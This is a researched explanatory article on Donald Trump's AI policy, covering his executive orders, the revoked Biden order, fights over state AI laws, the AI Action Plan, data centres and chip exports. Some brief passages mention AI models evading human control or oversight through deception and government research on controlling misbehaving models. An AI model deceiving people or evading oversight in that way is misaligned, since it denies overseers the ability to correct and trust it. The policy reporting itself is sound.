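# Donald Trump's AI policy and his public views on AI risk

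## What had Trump done and said about AI before his second term?

Donald Trump was president of the United States from January 2017 to January 2021 and returned to office in January 2025. In 2019 he became the first president to sign an executive order on AI (Fortune, 2024), though he said little about it during his first term. His record matters because Congress had still passed no broad AI law when he returned, which left the president to set most American AI policy.

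### What an executive order can do

Those instructions are mostly executive orders, which are written directives from the president, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines them, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Presidents have still issued them since George Washington. An order has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it.

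A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use the authority and money they have, set them deadlines and demand reports. He cannot use one to carry out a policy that the law does not otherwise authorise. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service overview, says that an order that contradicts a statute has no effect unless the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority over the matter. An order also cannot by itself repeal a state law. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one.

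Executive orders are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke them, and Congress can cancel the effect of any order that relies on power it delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a Clinton order that George W. Bush revoked in February 2001. Barack Obama then revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009.

### The first term

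Trump's first administration was slow to take up AI. In 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that job losses from AI were so far off that they were "not even on my radar screen". A year later, according to Fortune, Trump's top technology adviser was telling company leaders that such losses were "inevitable".

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which created the American AI Initiative. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority and budget for it, but only from money Congress appropriated. Agencies also had to look for ways to open their data and models to outside researchers, and several had to give AI work priority on government supercomputers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had 180 days to plan the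 government's part in writing technical standards. Fellowship and training programmes were to favour American citizens. The order also called for a separate plan, which could be secret, to protect the American lead from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

Safety and trust were secondary aims of the order. Trump wanted to reduce barriers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI, build public confidence in it, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The technical standards were meant to make AI systems reliable and harder to attack.

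The order also gave the White House budget office 180 days to advise regulators on private-sector AI, but the final advice took 21 months. Russell Vought (2020), then the budget director, told agencies in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to "an impossibly high standard". Before writing a rule, agencies were to weigh its effect on innovation and compare the AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. A regulator would, for example, judge a self-driving car against human drivers. Where a rule seemed unnecessary, agencies could use waivers, pilot schemes or voluntary frameworks.

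The ninth of the memo's ten principles was "safety and security," by which Vought meant systems that work as intended and resist hackers and malicious use. The memo covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Vought also told agencies that they could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws, which Trump began to fight in earnest in his second term.

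*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, credited the memo with a sensible scope and with calling for stronger protection where risks were higher. But it objected that the memo framed its ten principles as a checklist an agency had to complete before it could regulate at all. That seems a fair reading, since Vought wrote that agencies should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and he set no comparable test for leaving a harm unregulated.

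Trump signed his other order on AI, Executive Order 13960, on 3 December 2020, a month after he lost the election. The order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), required civilian agencies to keep their AI "safe, secure, and resilient", make its workings understandable to the people who relied on it, and assign clear human responsibility for it. Agencies had to list their uses of AI every year and repair or retire any system that did not meet these standards. They also had to keep a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that strayed from its intended use. Trump exempted defence, intelligence and AI research, and the order applied to private developers only as suppliers to the government.

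The Biden administration kept these policies, but agencies were slow to carry them out. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), called for better reporting and tracking. In a later review, HAI wrote that earlier assessments of both orders had found "weak and inconsistent implementation".

In May 2019, under the first Trump administration, the United States was one of 42 countries to approve the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), written for the Commerce Department, listed safety and security among the five principles, along with transparency and accountability, and presented them as consistent with Trump's order. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though the OECD pointed out that its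 older privacy guidelines underlie many national privacy laws.

The American motive was partly defensive. An OECD official told the National Observer (2019) that Washington worried that Europe would set the world's rules after passing its data protection law, and wanted to keep some control over international agreements. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, stressed "flexible, light touch policy environments" when he announced American support in Paris, according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*.

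### The Biden order

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the Biden order") on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Biden order differed from Trump's two orders mainly in placing duties on private developers. It imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

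In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden told the commerce secretary to require regular reports from any company that was building, or planned to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Neither of Trump's orders had mentioned that last danger. The closest they came was the 2020 instruction about switching off government systems that didn't work as intended.

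A company had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it). It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and report what it had done in response.

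It is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the reporting duty was based on the amount of computation used. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

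This part of the order only required developers to report. It did not require them to get a licence or reach a minimum test score, and a company with alarming test results could report them and still release the model.

Biden also set out eight principles, including support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. He had NIST write guidelines for red-team testing, ordered yearly assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, and asked for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. He also promised ways to label AI-generated content.

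Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* put the total at 150 requirements. Agencies moved faster on them than they had on Trump's orders. Of the 21 due in the first 90 days, Stanford HAI could confirm that eleven were complete and eight were under way. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the results included a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes and guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits.

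### What Trump said in 2024

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Two months later Trump seemed to want more done about AI. When Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business asked him about a digital dollar, he called it very dangerous, then brought up AI unprompted as "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything, because there's no real solution". He had just seen a fake video in which he appeared to endorse a product. "Even experts can't tell the difference," he said, according to the fullest account, in The Washington Times (2024). He called this a tremendous security problem and said that something "has to be done fast", without saying what. The subject was in the news. The Hill's *Trump* noted that in January a robocall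 imitating Biden's voice had told New Hampshire residents not to vote.

He discussed the fake advertisement again in June on *Impaulsive*, YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* quotes him calling AI a "superpower" and its abilities "alarming". The longer quotation in the Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump* shows that "alarming" referred to deepfakes, synthetic videos or recordings that pass for a real person.

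This time he went further, imagining a fake president announcing that 13 nuclear missiles would hit their targets in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. He said he had asked Elon Musk whether Russia or China could tell that the speaker was not him, and Musk had said there was no way. "They have, maybe, a counterattack," Trump added, in the Washington Examiner's version, *Trump says he used AI to rewrite one of his speeches*.

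The scenario has some precedent. TIME pointed to December 2016, when a fake news story led Pakistan's defence minister to direct a nuclear threat at Israel. A government would presumably check its radar and satellites before firing, but it would have only minutes to do so.

He was also impressed by AI. Someone had shown him it rewriting one of his speeches in about 15 seconds, and he predicted that speechwriting would disappear as a trade. He told Paul that America had to "take the lead over China" and needed enormous amounts of electricity to do it.

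It is harder to establish whether Trump worried about AI escaping human control. He expressed no such fear in the press accounts of the two interviews. The closest he came was a parting remark quoted in The Hill's *Trump says one of his speeches was ‘rewritten with AI’*: "It's really powerful stuff, AI, so let's see how it all works out." The dangers he described in any detail involved people using AI to deceive others. The Biden order, which Trump had already promised to scrap, addressed some of these dangers with plans for labelling synthetic content.

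### The platform and the investors

On 8 July 2024, the Republican Party made the promise to repeal the Biden order official in its platform (Republican Party, 2024). In two sentences under the heading "Champion Innovation", the party said the order held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people building AI, and it instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It did not say which left-wing ideas it meant, though the order's passages on equity and civil rights are the most likely target. It also did not say what should happen to the safety reports.

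Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, supported repeal, telling TIME that the order burdened small firms and risked handing the technological lead to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who also backed repeal, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

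On the other side, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told TIME that repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero". TIME also reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely powerful AI. The wording made caution sound appealing, but the lack of a gap between the parties is striking. Repeal might change less than either side first expected, since most leading developers had agreed at a summit in Seoul that May to voluntarily share safety-test information with governments.

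The platform suited a group of technology investors who were moving towards Trump. On 16 July Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and both long-time Democrats, endorsed him in a podcast. Eleven days earlier, in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), they had called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups.

AI was only one of Andreessen and Horowitz's reasons for endorsing Trump. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen called a Biden proposal to tax unrealised capital gains the "final straw". The pair were also angry about the treatment of cryptocurrency firms. On AI, Andreessen said Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies large enough to cope with regulation. He also said White House officials had told the pair that the government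 could classify whole areas of mathematics as state secrets. The order's text gives little support to the cartel claim, since it stopped nobody from training a model and its thresholds spared small developers. Andreessen's argument about where such rules might lead was stronger.

Others in the technology industry had already backed Trump. David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million, according to *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024). Musk also endorsed Trump. Sacks posted a list of supporters, reprinted in Fortune (2024), that included Peter Thiel and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, was a former venture capitalist who had told a Senate hearing that AI regulation could "entrench the tech incumbents".

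Trump had made the repeal pledge in Iowa half a year before the fundraiser, so this money alone does not explain it. The investors' influence is clearer in how he talked about AI afterwards. Gizmodo reported that on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, Trump said the "geniuses from Silicon Valley" at Sacks's house had made him realise how much electricity AI would need. In July he spoke for 92 minutes at the Republican convention and mentioned AI once, to say that it would take twice the electricity the country then had.

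## Which AI rules has Trump removed, added or tried to block?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to immigration. He did not replace the AI order that day.

The duty to report large training runs and safety tests ended at once because only Biden's order required it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. From then on, no federal rule required companies to tell the government that they were training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or what their tests had found.

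Three days later, Trump set out his new policy in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's 2019 order had listed safe testing among its goals, but the new one mentioned safety only when citing the title of Biden's order. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which they published in July 2025.

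He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that hindered the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". That condition protected rules with their own legal basis. For example, the 2024 rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes rests on the Affordable Care Act, so revoking the order did not repeal it.

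### What the administration rewrote

Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, dated 3 April 2025, kept much of the old system. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of how they use AI. They must also test an AI system, assess its likely impact and arrange for human oversight before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect someone's rights or safety, such as whether to grant a benefit. But the budget office dropped a specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and told agencies to prefer American products.

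The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up inside NIST to test advanced models, also survived. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. He kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added the study of foreign AI systems. CAISI was still in place when the administration wanted frontier models reviewed in 2026.

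### Two new rules

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires vendors to follow two principles when they sell large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to federal agencies. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking these terms may also have to pay for removing the model.

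Trump could point to a real failure, since Google's Gemini had produced images of America's founders as people of other races in 2024. But his examples of ideological dogma, such as critical race theory and "transgenderism", all came from one side of politics, which fits poorly with a demand for neutrality. The budget office's December 2025 guidance was milder than the order's title suggests. A vendor can largely comply by providing documents that explain how its model works and what uses it permits. The order applies only to what companies sell to the federal government.

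Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, after the House had approved it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A later president cannot revoke the act, because Congress passed it.

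Melania Trump campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which addresses some of the concern her husband raised about deepfakes in 2024. It would not cover the example he imagined, a faked video of a president announcing a missile strike. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful material rather than check each complaint. Trump gave them an argument in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

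### The moratorium

While Congress was passing that law, House Republicans were trying to block state AI laws. In May 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of those laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote.

The Senate's budget rules do not allow provisions that have little to do with money, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays to extend internet service. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found that the revised text put the programme's entire $42.45 billion at risk, not only the new money in the bill. Lutnick promoted the measure as an end to "the chaos of 50 different state laws".

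Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed but did not give up on preemption. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

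### The order of December 2025

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In its text (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that 50 sets of state rules made compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He also accused states of forcing developers to build in ideological bias. His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make models produce false results.

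An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump looked for indirect ways to weaken them. State AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened, as the law firm ZwillGen told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a week after Trump's order.

Trump first ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Department of Justice memo creating it repeated the grounds Trump had suggested, including that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. Both grounds are hard to establish, because the Supreme Court upheld a California pig-welfare law in 2023 despite its effects on farmers in other states, and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

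The department made a different argument against Colorado's 2024 act, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and school admissions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that a company could comply only by monitoring how its system treated each group and adjusting the results. It said this would make the company treat people according to race or sex, even though no court had found anything unlawful. xAI said the act also wrote discrimination into law by exempting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

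Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Brianna Titone, one of the sponsors of the state's AI law, told Government Technology that the law did the opposite.

No court has decided who is right. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement that bars Colorado from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules, and the court record showed no request as of mid-November.

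Colorado did weaken its AI law, however. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that it drops the duty of reasonable care and the required risk programmes and impact assessments. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), attributed the rewrite to months of legal and political pressure. Some of that pressure came from inside the state. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traced the new text to several years of local negotiation, and News From The States reported that Polis had expressed "reservations" about the original when he signed it in 2024. Federal pressure probably hastened a change that many Colorado Democrats already wanted.

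The administration has been less successful in Minnesota. In August 2026 the state banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to show a clothed person naked, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again supported a challenge by xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed, and under the judge's reasoning it could still win its free-speech argument later.

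The case was awkward for the government because Trump had signed a law against publishing such images the year before. The Minnesota ban targets the tools used to make the images, while the federal law makes it a crime to publish them.

### Money and federal agencies

Trump also tried to use federal money to discourage state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that made models alter truthful answers or forced companies to disclose information in ways that violated the Constitution. States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the federal broadband (BEAD) money left over after they had paid for connections. The programme's original rules let states spend this money on things such as telehealth, cybersecurity and job training.

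Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to sign a binding promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

About $21 billion of BEAD money remains, and Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, reported that Texas and North Carolina each expected more than $1 billion. But the threat to withhold it depends on the list, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had published neither the list nor the funding rules. In September the department invited states to spend some of the money on homes that the first round had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses would have to wait until officials knew the cost. The new round could take 277 days, which would run into June 2027. One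 estimate puts its cost at between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave less money to withhold.

Any attempt to withhold the money would probably end up in court. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the programme, wrote in March that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and did not allow the department to hold back money that Congress had approved. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* published his warning that the dispute could tie up the programme for years.

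Trump also gave instructions to two independent regulators. Once Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The argument is roughly that customers expect truthful answers, so a state that makes a company alter them is making it deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

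The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026, four months late. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that the commission would also pursue companies that secretly steer their models towards ideological ends. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that the FTC had not shown how obeying a consumer-protection law deceives anyone. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that the commission has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has not overridden, and that judging the accuracy of AI answers would make it a censor. Even a final policy statement would mainly announce how the FTC interprets the law, and a judge would have to accept that interpretation before a state law could be struck down.

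### The bills in Congress

An act of Congress is the most secure way to preempt state AI laws, and Trump told two advisers to draft a proposal for one. He told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state measures on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law, so the order does not stop the Task Force from suing over a state child-safety law.

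The four-page proposal appeared in March 2026. Axios called it "more a list of priorities" than a plan, and Congress has been trying to fill in the details since. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading developers would also face audits twice a year.

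That offer is far more serious than the 2025 moratorium, which gave the states nothing in return. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

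By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the earlier draft, it would override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Democrats, who won both chambers in the November midterms, will then decide what replaces them.

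### The state laws that went ahead

Meanwhile, the states have brought back part of what Trump revoked. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the Biden order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report risks.

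New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act has many of the same requirements as California's law, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

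Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Biden order did not require outside audits.

States are also using the courts. On 15 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

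### The argument over one national rule

The case for a single standard is strongest for AI models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it may have to design the model to meet the strictest state's rules. California's legislators can then end up setting policy for Texas. The number of proposals adds to the worry. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

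Trump's concern for start-ups applies better to Colorado's original act, which could have burdened a small firm that used AI to screen job applicants, than to the frontier laws. The main duties in the frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the laws are similar enough that a company could meet most of their requirements with one set of procedures.

State officials of both parties have objected that the federal government wants to remove their rules before writing any of its own. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it the following month. Axios reported that the White House has since been calling legislators in Republican states to get individual AI bills changed.

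Some of Trump's best-known allies on the populist right are among the critics. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, used his *War Room* show to campaign against the moratorium. He dismissed the December order as unenforceable and blamed it on technology executives who he said were enriching themselves at the expense of Trump's voters. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected on federalism grounds, saying states should be free to try different approaches. He also supports some federal rules, and in September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to government testing before release.

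Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that stripping states of their authority over AI would be a "subsidy to Big Tech" and would leave them unable to protect children or limit data centres' demands on local water and electricity. When Trump announced that he would sign an order anyway, DeSantis replied that only Congress could override the states.

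## How does the administration try to win the AI race, and is it working?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free model that came close to the best American ones and said it had trained it cheaply. On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" as American technology shares fell. He also thought it might be good news, because American companies could use the cheaper methods too.

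### What the plan means by winning

On 23 July 2025 Trump's advisers published "Winning the Race", the AI Action Plan he had ordered in January. DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes its aim as achieving the president's "vision of global AI dominance". The plan is a programme for federal agencies and has no legal force of its own.

*White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists more than 90 actions under three pillars. Under the first, innovation, agencies are to remove rules that slow AI down, use more AI themselves and encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The second covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. Under the third, diplomacy and security, the government is to sell American AI to allies and keep the best chips from rivals.

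The plan's introduction predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits, but the plan doesn't define what would count as winning the race. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, tended to judge success by how much of the world used American chips and models. Others in Washington care more about having the most capable AI and keeping it from China's army. The two goals are usually compatible, but they conflict over whether to sell chips to China.

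### The safety provisions

The plan also contains a fair amount about safety. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to trust in defence. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it misbehaves). It also calls for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

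Another provision concerns custom synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order by post. Someone who had used AI to design a dangerous virus might buy the parts this way. The plan would make federally funded institutions use suppliers that check the sequence and the customer. It would also have suppliers share information, so that a customer rejected by one company cannot simply go to another. A buyer with no federal funding could still look for a supplier that does not check. In a May 2025 order, Trump had already given officials 90 days to revise the government's screening rules, but they missed the deadline.

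The administration's AI Action Plan pleasantly surprised some of the people who worry most about AI. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks AI could cause human extinction, disliked the talk of a race but approved of most of the proposals. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, welcomed the plan's testing and research. But it also wanted a law making developers disclose how they manage risks, and it objected to Trump's decision that month to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume some sales to China.

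The AI Now Institute and dozens of other groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", in which they accused the White House of writing policy for large technology companies. Supporters of the White House plan were right about its research agenda, which is more specific than anything in Trump's first-term orders. But testing remained voluntary, and nothing in the White House plan would stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on the tests.

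### Building data centres

Trump began with data centre construction. On 21 January 2025, he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The money was private, but Trump offered to help by using emergency powers, mainly to get the projects enough electricity.

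Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had started in 2024, under Biden. By September 2025 part of the site was running, and OpenAI counted more than $400 billion of investment and nearly seven gigawatts of capacity across its planned sites. Almost all of that was still only planned. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a proposed expansion at Abilene.

The wider building boom is real, however. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors early in 2026 to expect roughly $650 billion of combined capital spending that year, much of it on AI. That spending did not depend on Stargate and is more than Stargate promised over four years.

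Trump tried to speed this up with an executive order on data centre permits, signed the day the plan came out. It covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It directs agencies to exempt more of them from long environmental reviews and to offer federal land. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Trump revoked a January 2025 order by Biden that had also offered federal land but tied it to clean energy.

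Most data centres stand on private land, where developers need local zoning approval and a grid connection. A president controls neither, so federal permits are often not the main obstacle. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), using CNBC's count, reports that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

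Trump had anticipated the problem, and in March 2026 he had large technology companies sign a pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. By September he was also blaming China for stirring up the anger, but residents interviewed by the South China Morning Post disputed this. So far the votes affect only a few towns, but they show that building data centres, the part of the plan with the most money behind it, is unpopular with voters.

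### Chips for friends

A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not buy them. Most other countries could each buy up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though approved companies could get more. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

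Nvidia and several governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The promised replacement took much longer. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the administration formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Trump made deals with individual countries instead of using caps. He announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi while touring the Gulf in May 2025, and officials discussed letting the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain also arranged to buy chips. The first big approvals, in November 2025, were smaller. They allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

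The Gulf states have money and energy, and Sacks argued that they would turn to Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, if America refused to sell them chips. Critics feared that the chips would leak to China, or that the Gulf would host computers that America needs at home. Both arguments have merit, so the conditions on each export licence matter more than the announced totals.

The July 2025 plan extended this approach to other countries. Under a separate order, groups of American companies can propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and security for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy.

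### Chips for China

The administration's policy towards China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Three months later it lifted the ban, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

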